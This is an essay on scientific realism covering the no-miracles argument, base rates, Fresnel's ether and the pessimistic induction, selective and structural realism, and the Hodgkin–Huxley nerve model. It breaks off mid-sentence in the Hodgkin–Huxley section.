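Fitting known facts can be easy. In *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, Musgrave imagines a scientist who guesses that a quantity *P* depends linearly on another quantity *Q*. She measures *P* = 3 when *Q* = 0 and *P* = 10 when *Q* = 1, and concludes that *P* = 7*Q* + 3. Her formula fits both measurements because she used them to find it, so testing it would take a third measurement.

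Philosophers have defined a novel prediction in two main ways. On the temporal account, a prediction is novel if nobody knew the fact when the theorist proposed the theory. Imre Lakatos, who made novel predictions the mark of a progressive research program, at first held a similar view. Oddly, on the temporal account, the support for a theory can depend on whether an experimenter published a week before or after the theorist. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed a heuristic account, on which a fact is novel for a theory if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. Lakatos came to accept this change, and Musgrave defines novelty the same way.

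Neptune's position was novel on both accounts. Jérôme Lalande had recorded the planet twice in May 1795, mistaking it for a star, but this does not affect its novelty on the heuristic account. The errors in the predicted position of Uranus were not novel on either account, because Le Verrier knew about them and used them to build his hypothesis.

The two accounts disagree about Mercury. On the temporal account, Einstein's result was not novel, because astronomers had known about the 43 arcseconds for decades. Zahar counted it as novel because Einstein had not built the theory to produce it. But it is hard to say exactly what Einstein used to build the theory. In 1913 he and Michele Besso had calculated an advance of only 18 arcseconds from an earlier version. Einstein later listed this among his reasons for abandoning that version, though he did not get the equations of the next one from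 Mercury's orbit.

Roger White gives a reason to care about how a theory was built. If a theorist designs a theory to fit certain data, the design explains the fit, whether or not the theory is true. But the design cannot explain why the theory fits data that the theorist was not aiming at. A good explanation of that fit is that the theorist's way of choosing theories tends to lead to the truth.

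### The no-miracles argument as an inference to the best explanation

Putnam's line about miracles is a slogan more than an argument. The usual way to turn it into an argument is to treat it as an inference to the best explanation, like the inference from scratching and missing cheese to a mouse. Musgrave sets out the general pattern like this:

1. We may reasonably believe the best explanation we have of any fact.
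2. *F* is a fact.
3. *H* explains *F*, and does so better than any rival we know of.
4. So we may reasonably believe *H*.

For the no-miracles argument, *F* is the fact that a theory's predictions are correct, and *H* is the claim that the theory is true. Musgrave concludes that it is reasonable to believe the theory if it is the best explanation we have, even if it later turns out to be wrong, as the mouse explanation might.

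Newton's theory is false, so its truth cannot explain the discovery of Neptune. Musgrave answers that a partly successful theory owes its success to a part that is true. "All swans are white" is false but works well for bird-watchers in Europe, because all European swans are white. Similarly, a realist can say that Newton's laws hold very nearly for slow bodies in weak gravity, and that Le Verrier needed nothing more. An anti-realist can reply that this restricted claim might only be about how planets move, which is observable. To support realism, one would have to show that the true part also includes something unobservable.

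Musgrave argues that an anti-realist cannot use the same pattern of inference to conclude only that the theory is right about everything observable. Rain explains why the streets are wet, but "things look just as they would if it had rained" explains nothing. Likewise, saying that the phenomena are as if a theory were true only restates the theory's success. Musgrave seems right about explanation, but van Fraassen does not accept that every success needs an explanation.

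In *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, Worrall argues that anti-realists rely on much the same reasoning. He borrows an example from Henri Poincaré. Kepler found that all of Tycho's observed positions for a planet lay on one ellipse, and he concluded that the planet always moves on that ellipse, not that Tycho had happened to look only when the planet was crossing it. Anti-realists accept such generalizations about observable things even though nobody has checked every case, so they need grounds for distrusting the same reasoning when it leads to something unobservable.

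Richard Boyd and Stathis Psillos defend a broader version of the argument. Scientists design experiments and choose methods by relying on theories they already accept, and these methods reliably lead to correct predictions. Boyd and Psillos say the best explanation is that the accepted theories are approximately true. They present this explanation as a scientific hypothesis about science.

Frost-Arnold objects that scientists would not accept a hypothesis like that. They generally reject explanations that neither make new predictions nor connect facts that had seemed unrelated. One example is the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Another is Kepler's early idea that the five regular solids, nested inside one another, determine the number and spacing of the planets. Le Verrier's hypothesis predicted where astronomers would find a new planet, but the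 hypothesis that successful theories are approximately true does not seem to predict anything that scientists did not already expect. Realists who say that philosophers should use only the methods of science, as Boyd and Psillos do, have trouble answering this objection. It does not affect someone who argues for particular theories from their predictions.

### Two replies from anti-realists

Larry Laudan and Arthur Fine argued that the no-miracles argument is circular. Anti-realists doubt that inference to the best explanation is reliable when it leads to conclusions about unobservable things. Realists defend their view with an inference of this kind, from the success of science to the truth of its theories, so anyone who doubts such inferences has no reason to accept this one.

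Psillos replies that the argument is not circular in a damaging way, because its conclusion is not one of its premises. The argument only uses a rule of inference that its conclusion supports. He adds that people can gain knowledge by following a reliable rule without first proving it reliable, much as they trust memory even though they can check it only by relying on other memories. This may reassure someone who already trusts inference to the best explanation, but it gives a skeptic no reason to trust it, because bad rules can also support themselves, as when someone consults a crystal ball to find out whether crystal balls are reliable.

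Van Fraassen's best-known reply appeals to selection. Mice run from cats because mice that didn't run left few descendants. Similarly, he argues, current theories are successful because scientists have thrown out the unsuccessful ones, so their success would not be a miracle even if they weren't true.

Realists answer that this explains why the theories we have kept are successful, but not what makes any one of them succeed. Jarrett Leplin compared these theories to Wimbledon finalists. A strict qualifying process explains why only great players reach the final, but to explain why a particular finalist is great, we have to describe that player's speed and technique.

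The discovery of Neptune shows another limit of the selection explanation. By 1846 astronomers had kept Newton's theory because it fitted the motions of known bodies. That guaranteed the theory a good record up to then, but it did not guarantee that the theory would lead them to a planet they had never taken into account. Van Fraassen can say that scientists had selected a theory that captured a real regularity in how bodies move, which also held for Neptune. This is a better answer than survival alone, and it does not require belief in anything unobservable. But the realist will ask why a theory that describes gravity wrongly should capture that regularity so well.

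### The base-rate objection

Colin Howson argued in 2000 that the no-miracles argument is a well-known mistake in probability. Write *T* for "the theory is approximately true" and *S* for "the theory predicts successfully". Realists say that true theories usually succeed, so *P*(*S*|*T*), the probability of success given truth, is high. They also say that false theories rarely succeed, so *P*(*S*|¬*T*) is low. They conclude that a successful theory is probably true. But Bayes's theorem gives

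*P*(*T*|*S*) = *P*(*S*|*T*) × *P*(*T*) / *P*(*S*)

Here *P*(*S*) is the overall probability of success, for true and false theories together, and *P*(*T*) is the prior probability that the theory is true, before we know whether it succeeds. The realist's two premises do not determine *P*(*T*).

Suppose that true theories succeed with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.1. If half of all theories are true, a successful theory is true with probability 0.9. If only one theory in a hundred is true, then of 1,000 theories, 10 are true and 9 of those succeed, while 990 are false and 99 of those succeed. Only 9 of the 108 successful theories are true, so a successful theory is true with probability of about 0.08.

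Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, compare the no-miracles argument to reasoning from a medical test. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and the test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. About 51 people in a thousand will test positive, and only one of them will have the disease. People tend to forget how rare the disease is and to think that someone who tests positive almost certainly has it.

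In the medical case, doctors can find out how common the disease is by waiting to see who falls ill. Magnus and Callender point out that no later symptoms reveal which theories are true. If we could find out independently how many theories are true, we would not need the no-miracles argument. Otherwise, the realist has to assume that a fair number are true, which the anti-realist denies. Le Verrier's predictions are easier to check because astronomers could look for the planets, and they found that his method was right about Neptune and wrong about Vulcan.

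One realist response comes from Devitt (2019), who argues in *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* that the argument was only ever about well-established theories, so a low rate of truth among theories in general is irrelevant. This makes the claim more specific, but if the argument is about probabilities, realists still need to say how common truth is among well-established theories, which is the point in dispute.

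Psillos holds that we can sometimes reasonably ignore base rates, for example when scientists are already cautious about calling a theory true. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, replies that caution may not be enough. Even if scientists accept every true theory and only 1 percent of false ones, an accepted theory with a prior probability of 0.001 has only a 9 percent chance of being true. Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, also concluded that Psillos's attempt to rescue the argument fails.

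Worrall refuses to put the argument in terms of probabilities. He thinks it was always a mistake to defend the success of science as a whole, and that realists should base their case on single theories with striking predictions. Magnus and Callender also favor arguing case by case, for instance about whether atoms exist, but Worrall says that such arguments still rely on the intuition that a striking success would be an odd coincidence if the theory were far from true. He may well be right, but as Dyck notes, the argument then persuades only people who already accept inference to the best explanation, and it leaves the realist less able to answer the pessimistic induction.

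### Estimating the prior from a field's record

In 2018 Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed a way to estimate the missing prior. They look at a whole field of research and ask what fraction of the theories that scientists tested there turned out to predict successfully. They treat that fraction as the probability *P*(*S*) that the next theory in the field will succeed, before anyone has tested it. The theories that succeed are either true or false, so

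*P*(*S*) = *P*(*S*|*T*)*P*(*T*) + *P*(*S*|¬*T*)[1 − *P*(*T*)]

and solving this for the prior gives

*P*(*T*) = [*P*(*S*) − *P*(*S*|¬*T*)] / [*P*(*S*|*T*) − *P*(*S*|¬*T*)]

Suppose again that true theories succeed with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.1, and that 30 percent of tested theories succeed. The prior is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. If the next theory also succeeds, the probability that it is true rises to 0.9 × 0.25/0.3 = 0.75. A field can therefore support realism about its successful theories even if most of its theories fail. But the result changes quickly as the success rate approaches 0.1, the rate at which false theories would succeed anyway:

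| Share of tested theories that succeed | Prior probability of truth | Probability of truth after success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.12 | 0.025 | 0.19 |

The calculation requires a record of failures as well as successes. Magnus and Callender had already argued, against a simpler version of the idea, that nobody can count or fairly sample all the theories scientists have considered. Textbooks would not provide a fair sample, since the theories in them are there largely because they succeeded. Nyström (2025) defends the repair in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, answering that a realist needs only a rough range. That is reasonable when the success rate is clearly high. In the example above, though, the difference between 12 and 30 percent decides the matter, and probably nobody could estimate a field's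 success rate that closely.

Dawid and Hartmann also treat a new theory as a random draw from its field. Boge (2018) questions this in *An argument against global no miracles arguments*. He imagines a group of weather forecasters in ancient Greece who have had some success, and a stranger who arrives and starts forecasting too. Boge sees no reason to expect the stranger to do as well as the others just because they all talk about the weather. Nyström replies that if we know nothing else about the stranger, the group's record is the best guide we have, and that anyone who expects a new theory to do worse should say what is different about it.

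Boge's second objection is that a field may contain several successful theories that contradict one another. Nuclear physicists, for example, use models that make conflicting assumptions about how strongly the particles in a nucleus interact. If a field's theories fall into five groups and no two groups can both be right, Boge says that the prior for any one theory should be at most one in five, which is lower than the 0.25 obtained from a success rate of 30 percent. Nyström accepts the arithmetic but blames the realist's assumption about how often false theories succeed. If so many incompatible theories succeed, that rate must be higher than realists suppose. This saves the method of estimating the prior but removes a premise that the realist needs. Nyström says explicitly that the repair makes the no-miracles argument valid but does not show that its premises are true.

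Dyck gives another reason to doubt that false theories rarely succeed. Scientists discard hopeless theories before testing, so the false theories they do test are more likely to succeed than an arbitrary false theory, which would almost certainly fail. The same issue arises when philosophers apply the frequency-based argument to trained networks such as AlphaFold, because training also discards what does not work.

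A modest increase in the probability that a false theory succeeds can reverse the conclusion. If that probability is 0.2 instead of 0.1 and the overall success rate stays at 30 percent, the prior probability that a theory is true falls to about 0.14, and the probability that a successful theory is true falls from 0.75 to about 0.43. Each successful but false theory that anti-realists cite in support of the pessimistic induction is a reason to raise the estimate of how often false theories succeed.

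## Fresnel's theory of light and the pessimistic induction

In 1818 the French engineer Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a competition at the Academy of Sciences in Paris. One of the judges thought a prediction that followed from the theory was absurd, but it turned out to be correct. Physicists still use the formulas Fresnel later found for reflection. But he thought light was a vibration in the ether, an elastic medium that filled all space, and no such medium exists. His theory has become a standard example for the pessimistic induction, the anti-realists' argument from successful theories that turned out to be false.

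### The bright spot

Most physicists in Paris at the time thought light was a stream of particles. Fresnel treated it as a wave and assumed that every point on an advancing wave sends out small waves of its own. To find the brightness at some place, he added up the small waves that arrive there. The place is bright if their crests arrive together, and dark if crests from one part of the wave meet troughs from another and cancel.

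One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, favored the particle theory of light. He worked out that if Fresnel's theory was right, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its center. According to Worrall, the spot should be as bright as if the disc were not there. Another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment with a disc two millimeters across and saw the spot.

The spot appears because the center of the shadow is equally far from every point on the disc's edge, so waves from all around the edge arrive in step. We can explain its brightness by dividing the wave into rings, where light from each ring travels half a wavelength farther than light from the ring inside it. Neighboring rings nearly cancel, and together the rings add up to about half the contribution of the innermost ring. A small disc blocks the first few rings, and the rest add up to about half the contribution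 of the first uncovered ring, which is almost as large as that of the innermost ring.

Two astronomers had seen such a spot about a century earlier, but Fresnel had not used their observations to build his theory, so the prediction was novel in the sense that Zahar and Musgrave prefer. Worrall warns that the history was less clear-cut than the familiar story. For example, Poisson still did not accept the wave theory.

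### The same formulas from a different theory

By 1821 experiments with polarized light had convinced Fresnel that light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel. Such waves pass through solids but not through ordinary fluids, so the ether had to be something like an elastic solid, even though the planets move through it without slowing down. In 1823 he used this picture to calculate how much light a transparent surface reflects.

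Let *i* be the angle between the incoming ray and the perpendicular to the surface, and *r* the corresponding angle for the ray inside the glass. The two are related by sin *i* = *n* sin *r*, where *n* is the refractive index, about 1.5 for glass. Fresnel found that the reflected wave's amplitude, as a fraction of the incoming wave's, is

−sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*)

for light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the rays, and

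tan(*i* − *r*) / tan(*i* + *r*)

for light that vibrates within that plane. Brightness goes with the square of the amplitude. As the incoming ray approaches the perpendicular, both fractions approach (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) in size. For glass this is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, and 0.2² = 0.04, so a glass surface reflects about 4 percent of the light that falls straight on it. At 45 degrees it reflects about 9 percent of the first kind of light and less than 1 percent of the second.

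The sine formula follows from two assumptions. Let the incoming wave have amplitude 1, the reflected wave *a*, and the wave in the glass *b*. Fresnel assumed that the ether on the two sides of the surface moves together:

1 + *a* = *b*

He also assumed that no energy is lost. He thought the ether was equally stiff everywhere but denser in glass, which implies that a wave of a given amplitude carries *n* times as much energy in glass as in air. Allowing for the angles, this gives

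cos *i* (1 − *a*²) = *n* cos *r* · *b*²

Dividing the second equation by the first gives

cos *i* (1 − *a*) = *n* cos *r* · *b*

and solving for *a* gives the sine formula.

In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell concluded that light is a wave in electric and magnetic fields. In his theory, *a* and *b* are strengths of an electric field instead of movements of the ether. The electric field along the surface must be the same on both sides, so 1 + *a* = *b*. The magnetic field along the surface must also match, so cos *i* (1 − *a*) = *n* cos *r* · *b*. These are Fresnel's equations, so they have the same solution. The tangent formula follows from both theories in a similar way.

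Maxwell believed in an elastic ether, although his equations do not require one, and he thought it was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Physicists gave up the ether only after Einstein published the special theory of relativity in 1905.

### Laudan's list

People worried about discarded theories long before philosophers turned the worry into an argument. In Paris in the 1890s, the critic Ferdinand Brunetière declared science at least partly bankrupt, and Leo Tolstoy predicted that later generations would regard some of the science of his day as people then regarded medieval scholasticism. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, gave the best-known modern version. He assumed that a theory cannot be even approximately true if its central terms refer to nothing. If there were no genes, for example, no theory of genes could be close to the truth.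 He then listed theories that were once successful but whose central terms, as far as we know, do not refer:

- the crystalline spheres of ancient and medieval astronomy
- the humoral theory of medicine, which traced illness to an imbalance of bodily fluids
- the effluvial theory of static electricity, in which charged bodies give off a subtle vapor
- geology based on catastrophes, including a worldwide flood
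- the phlogiston theory, in which burning things release a substance called phlogiston
- the caloric theory, in which heat is a fluid
- the vibratory theory of heat
- theories of a vital force in living things
- the electromagnetic ether
- the optical ether
- the theory of circular inertia
- theories of spontaneous generation

Laudan said he could extend the list "ad nauseam". He guessed that for every successful past theory whose terms we still think refer to real things, one could find half a dozen whose terms we think do not. He also argued that theories about real things can fail. Atomic chemistry did so badly in the eighteenth century that most chemists gave it up, and Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents was unsuccessful for about thirty years.

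Philosophers read the list in two ways. Some treat it as a sample and infer that, because most successful past theories were false, most successful present theories probably are too. Others treat each theory on the list as a counterexample to the claim that successful theories are approximately true. Norton (2026) points out in *Small-r realism* that Laudan never described the argument as an induction.

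Peter Lewis objected in 2001 that the inductive version makes the same mistake about base rates that Howson found in the no-miracles argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* explains, if true theories are rare, most successful theories can be false even when nearly all false theories fail the test of success. A long list of successful but false theories may therefore show only that true theories used to be rare. Lewis's objection defends success as a test of truth, but it gives no reason to think that true theories are common now.

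Lyons prefers the second reading. If it would take a miracle for a false theory to make successful novel predictions, there should be no such theories, but there are. Moti Mizrahi replies that realists need only say that success is a reliable sign of truth, much as flying is typical of birds even though kiwis cannot fly. Worrall thinks this claim is too weak for realists, because if even a minority of strikingly successful theories were radically false, it would no longer be plausible that such success without truth would take a miracle. That seems right, so a realist who relies on the no-miracles argument needs a specific answer about Fresnel, whatever proportion of other successful theories turned out to be true.

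### Unconceived alternatives

In 2006 Kyle Stanford proposed an induction about scientists instead of theories, which he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than every rival they can think of. This method is good only if they have thought of the right theory. Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their own time supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. He concluded that scientists today are probably in the same position. By alternatives he means ordinary scientific theories, not the artificial ones that philosophers invent to copy another theory's predictions.

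Fresnel's case fits this argument well. Physicists in the 1820s were choosing between particles and waves in a medium. The bright spot was strong evidence against particles, so it seemed to support the ether. Nobody had thought of a wave in a field that needs no medium, although such a wave would produce the same spot.

Lyons complains that Stanford does not show that the theories in his historical examples made novel predictions, and he offers another way to find rivals to a theory. Present physics implies that light behaves as Fresnel predicted except in some situations, such as when it knocks electrons out of a metal. So Fresnel's theory always had a rival that agreed with it everywhere except in those situations. We can construct as many rivals to a present theory as we like by adding untested exceptions to it. However, we needed particular discoveries to learn where Fresnel's theory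 fails, and the mere possibility of exceptions is a weak reason to expect any given exception.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more general objection that unconceived theories threaten realism only if they would radically change our picture of the world. Realists can accept that such theories exist if they would keep most of that picture. So Kyle Stanford's argument, like Laudan's, depends on how much of an old theory survives when scientists replace it.

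### Counting only novel predictions

Many realists start by shortening Laudan's list to theories in mature sciences, or to theories that made novel predictions. Musgrave wrote in 1985 that few of Laudan's theories, and arguably none, had made any such predictions. This reply works well for excluding the humoral theory of medicine, but it cannot exclude Fresnel's theory of light, which predicted the bright spot, as Laudan had mentioned in the same paper as his list.

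Laudan objected that some realists define a mature science as one in which new theories always preserve the old ones as limiting cases. The claim that mature sciences preserve their old theories is then true by definition, so no historical case could count against it. Worrall avoids this problem by defining a field as mature once its fundamental theory has made a successful novel prediction. By that standard, Fresnel's theory made optics mature.

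Lyons has collected about two dozen other theories that made novel predictions but that he considers false. Kepler, for example, thought that a force from a spinning Sun pushes the planets around, which led him to predict correctly that the Sun spins. The list is uneven, since it includes both the ancient idea that everything comes from water and Newtonian mechanics, which most realists would call approximately true.

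Lyons does not think that approximate truth explains success either. He imagines changing present physics by raising the charge of the electron by as little as a billionth, and nothing else. The altered theory is very close to ours, but its atoms are no longer electrically neutral, so it implies that ordinary matter repels itself. Almost all its predictions would fail. A theory can therefore be close to the truth and still be useless for prediction. Realists cannot use "approximately true" in a sense that is both loose enough to cover Fresnel's theory and strict enough to make success likely.

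The example does show that overall closeness is not enough, because some errors matter much more than others. But Fresnel's mistake about what vibrates made little difference to his calculations, while the altered charge would ruin nearly every prediction in chemistry. A realist can use this difference to say which of Fresnel's claims had to be right.

### Believing only the working parts

Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos each developed a form of selective realism in the 1990s. Kitcher distinguishes a theory's working posits, which contribute to its explanations, from its presuppositional posits, which apparently have to exist if the explanations are true. Psillos asks whether scientists could have derived a prediction without a given hypothesis, or with another reasonable hypothesis in its place. If they could, the success of the prediction does not support that hypothesis.

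The bright spot is an easy case for them. To predict it, Fresnel needed light to vary periodically and waves from different places to add up, but it didn't matter what was vibrating. In 1818 he had not yet concluded that light vibrates at right angles to its path, which implied that the ether was a solid. When he later changed his mind, the calculation stayed the same. In Kitcher's terms, the ether was a presuppositional posit. Physicists believed in it because they thought every wave must be a wave in something.

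The reflection formulas are a harder case, because Fresnel did use assumptions about the ether's motion and density to derive them. For such cases, Peter Vickers has proposed that a hypothesis does not deserve belief if it contributes to a prediction only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough. Fresnel's assumption that the ether moves together on both sides of the surface implies that some vibrating quantity has the same component along the surface on both sides. This weaker claim is enough for the derivation, and Maxwell's theory keeps it. The density assumption was also dispensable, since James MacCullagh and Franz Neumann derived Fresnel's formulas in the 1830s by assuming that the ether was equally dense everywhere.

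Lyons objects that this credits the wrong assumptions. He thinks a success should be credited to the assumptions scientists actually used to produce it, whether or not they could have managed with fewer. Fresnel used the ether, so on this view the ether should get some of the credit. A realist can answer that a successful prediction supports only the assumptions it required. This principle is reasonable, but Laudan had already pointed out that realists wanted successful tests to support a theory's deepest claims as well as its more superficial ones. If tests support only some parts of a theory, its central claims may be among the untested parts.

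Stanford objects that selective realists choose the working parts of an old theory with hindsight. They use present theories to decide both which parts were true and which parts produced the theory's successes, so it is no surprise that the two coincide.

Psillos replies that we can find the sources of a theory's success without looking at what replaced it. Einstein, for example, could see that Newton's law of attraction accounted for most of the motion of Mercury's perihelion, however he explained the remaining 43 arcseconds. Fresnel's case partly supports Psillos. Physicists in the 1840s could have compared Fresnel's derivation with MacCullagh's and Neumann's and concluded that the formulas did not depend on the density of the ether. But the comparison would not have led them to doubt the ether itself, which all three men assumed.

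Vickers (2013), in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, considers a recipe for identifying at least some of a theory's working and idle parts in advance. Norton doubts that anyone can reliably identify the indispensable parts when a theory is new. If he is right, selective realists can explain Fresnel's success but cannot say with much confidence which parts of present theories to believe.

### Believing only the structure

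In 1900, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré used Fresnel's formulas to answer people who called science bankrupt. He argued that theories collapse but the relations their equations express survive. Maxwell called electric current what Fresnel had called motion, but the relation between the quantities stayed the same. Poincaré thought science can discover such relations but not the nature of the things related.

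Worrall revived this idea in 1989 as structural realism, a form of selective realism. It holds that we should believe a theory's mathematical structure but not its account of what things are. On this view, Fresnel's predictions succeeded because he was right about the structure of light, even though he was wrong about what light is.

Worrall admitted that Fresnel's case is unusual, because Fresnel's equations passed into Maxwell's theory unchanged. More often an old equation is only a limiting case of a new one. In classical physics, for example, someone moving at speed *v* measures the position of an event as *x* − *vt*. In special relativity the result is (*x* − *vt*)/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light, and this approaches the classical formula only when *v* is much smaller than *c*. Norton adds that philosophers have defined structure in many ways and that we can't identify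 the part of a theory that survives until the theory has been replaced. When J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897, he had good evidence that it was a charged particle. A structural realist would have told him to believe only in the electron's structure, but he could not have known which part of his theory that was.

Ludwig Boltzmann made a related point in 1901 against physicists who wanted to keep equations and discard hypotheses about atoms. He argued that if past failures count against hypotheses, they also count against equations, unless the equations have survived. He also pointed out that his opponents had relied on assumptions about atoms to construct their equations. Atoms survived the revolutions of twentieth-century physics, so sometimes more than the mathematics lasts.

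The mathematician Max Newman raised a deeper objection in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell. Suppose all we know about five unobservable things is that some relation puts them in order, from first to fifth. In mathematics, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. We can put any five things in order just by listing them, so some such relation must exist. We therefore know only that there are at least five things.

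The same problem affects whole theories. To state only the structure of Fresnel's theory, we remove "ether" and its other theoretical terms and say only that some things and relations fit the equations and produce the observed brightness. Frank Ramsey introduced this way of rewriting a theory in 1929. By Newman's argument, the rewritten version is automatically true if the theory is right about everything observable and the world contains enough things. Structural realists would then believe little more than constructive empiricists do.

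A structural realist can reply that only real physical relations count, not arbitrary lists of pairs. But specifying which relations are real requires saying more than pure structure allows. We can say more in Fresnel's case, because he and Maxwell agreed that light involves something that vibrates at right angles to the ray, carries energy, and adds and cancels as waves do. This is less than Fresnel believed about the ether, but it is still a claim about something unobservable, and calling it "structure" makes it sound more abstract than it is.

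### Are old theories a fair sample?

Ludwig Fahrbach replies to the inductive version of Laudan's argument by questioning whether its examples are representative. He estimated in 2011 that the numbers of scientists and scientific papers had doubled every 15 to 20 years over the past three centuries. At that rate, about 95 percent of all scientific work had appeared in the previous 65 to 85 years. Laudan's examples are all older, and Fresnel's papers belong to the first 0.2 percent. Fahrbach says hardly any of the most successful theories of the last 50 to 80 years have been abandoned, and he concludes that today's best theories will probably last.

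Florian Müller objects that more papers need not mean proportionally more progress, because basic results usually take less work than advances in a highly developed field. Brad Wray objects that people could have used the same argument in the past and been wrong. In 1890, a physicist could have said that most scientific work was recent and that the best theories of the previous sixty years had survived. One of the best examples would have been the wave theory of light, including the ether, which Einstein made unnecessary in 1905.

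The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that Wray treats science in every period as equally far from the truth. The evidence for general relativity is much better than the evidence for crystalline spheres ever was, so general relativity is less likely to be overturned. This reply is convincing for crystalline spheres but less so for the ether, which had impressive evidence behind it. Fahrbach's argument also does not answer the second reading of Laudan's list, because a counterexample does not have to be recent.

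Mizrahi tried to replace Laudan's examples with a random sample. He collected 124 instances of "theory" from various sources, picked 40 at random, and found that scientists had abandoned only 15 percent of them. He inferred that most theories are in good standing. But some of the theories he counted as accepted may be abandoned later, so the figure cannot show how many are true.

Norton argues that the induction fails regardless of which theories are sampled. Following Elay Shech, he holds that an induction needs background facts to support it, and that the sciences differ too much in their methods and subject matter for the failure of one theory to tell us much about another. He also thinks the induction undermines itself. If we cannot trust the careful inductions of our best science, we have even less reason to trust a rough induction from a list of old theories. This last objection is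 weaker than it looks, because an anti-realist can trust inductions about observable things, including the record of past theories, and distrust only inferences to unobservable ones.

Norton's main objection, which he credits to Psillos, is that the pessimistic induction leaves out the present evidence. A chemist has specific evidence for the oxygen theory of combustion, and the failure of the phlogiston theory does not weaken it. Past failures should make us more cautious in judging a theory's evidence, but they cannot replace that judgment. Norton therefore defends a modest realism, in which experience can give very strong support to claims about unobservable things, but never certainty, and we have to judge the support for each claim separately. He compares this to a 20-year-old who expects each morning to survive the day and who, on average, will be right about 20,000 times and wrong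 once.

The comparison shows why fallible inferences can still be worth trusting, but nobody has counted the well-supported theories that failed the way actuaries have counted deaths. Examining the evidence case by case would not have stopped physicists from believing in the ether either. In 1850 they had excellent evidence that light was a wave, and every wave they understood traveled through a medium.

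## The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse

In 1952 two Cambridge physiologists, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, published equations that predict the shape and speed of a nerve impulse. They warned readers not to infer from the equations' success that the mechanism they had pictured was real, whereas Fresnel had believed in the ether his theory described. Biologists later found the parts of the nerve membrane that produce the impulse, so we can compare them with the model. Philosophers still disagree about whether the equations explained the impulse in 1952 or only described it.

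### The nerve impulse

A nerve cell sends signals along a fiber called an axon. At rest, the inside of the axon is typically 60 to 70 millivolts (mV) negative relative to the outside. During an impulse, or action potential, the voltage rises to about +35 mV, drops slightly below its resting value, and then recovers, all within a few milliseconds.

Ions, which are electrically charged atoms, carry the currents. Sodium ions are more concentrated outside the axon and potassium ions inside, so sodium flows in and potassium flows out when the membrane lets them through. The inflow of sodium raises the voltage, and the outflow of potassium lowers it.

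Hodgkin and Huxley studied the squid's giant axon, which is about half a millimeter across, wide enough to hold a long electrode. They used a voltage clamp, a circuit that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and records the current needed to keep it there. To separate the sodium current from the potassium current, they replaced the sodium in the surrounding seawater with choline.

Hodgkin and Huxley found that the voltage across the membrane controls its conductance to each ion, which is how easily that ion can cross. When they raised the voltage, the sodium conductance rose quickly and then fell, while the potassium conductance rose more slowly and stayed high. These changes explain the impulse in outline. A small rise in voltage lets in sodium, which raises the voltage further and lets in more sodium. Then the sodium conductance falls, and potassium flowing out brings the voltage back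 down.

### The equations

In *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction* (1952), Hodgkin and Huxley treated a patch of membrane as an electrical circuit with four parallel branches. With signs changed to modern usage, the total current through it is

*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + *ḡ*<sub>K</sub>*n*⁴(*V* − *V*<sub>K</sub>) + *ḡ*<sub>Na</sub>*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*<sub>Na</sub>) + *ḡ*<sub>L</sub>(*V* − *V*<sub>L</sub>)

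where *V* is the voltage measured from its resting level. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor of capacitance *C*. The others are the currents of potassium (K), of sodium (Na), and of a small leak of other ions (L). By Ohm's law, each is a conductance multiplied by a driving force. The driving force on potassium is *V* − *V*<sub>K</sub>, where *V*<sub>K</sub> is the voltage at which potassium has no net tendency to move either way. It lies about 12 mV below rest, and the corresponding voltage for sodium lies about 115 mV above rest.

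The constant *ḡ*<sub>K</sub> is the largest possible potassium conductance, and *n*⁴ is the fraction of it available at a given moment. The gating variable *n* lies between 0 and 1 and changes according to

d*n*/d*t* = *α*<sub>n</sub>(1 − *n*) − *β*<sub>n</sub>*n*

The rates *α*<sub>n</sub> and *β*<sub>n</sub> depend only on the voltage. The other gating variables, *m* and *h*, obey equations of the same form with their own rates.

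Hodgkin and Huxley used a fourth power because the potassium conductance rises after a delay but falls without one. If *n* rises from 0 toward 1 with a time constant *τ*, then after a tenth of *τ*, *n* is about 0.095 and *n*⁴ is less than 0.0001, so the conductance has barely risen. If *n* falls from 1 toward 0, then after the same time *n* is about 0.905 and *n*⁴ is about 0.67, so the conductance has already fallen by a third.

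They also suggested a physical picture in which potassium can cross the membrane only at places where four particles are all in the right position. If *n* is the probability that a given particle is in position, and the particles move independently, the probability that all four are in position is *n*⁴. Potassium can't cross until all four have moved into position, which takes time, but the path closes as soon as one moves away.

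Hodgkin and Huxley needed a sodium conductance that rises and then falls while the voltage stays high. The cube of *m* gives a quick rise after a short delay, and *h* falls more slowly and shuts the current off. In the physical picture, three particles open the path and a fourth can block it, so *m*³*h* is the probability that the three are in position and the fourth is not blocking. At rest, *m*³*h* is less than 0.0001.

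The capacitance, the equilibrium voltages, and the curves of conductance against time came from measurements. Hodgkin and Huxley then chose the powers and the formulas for the six rates to fit the curves. For potassium they used

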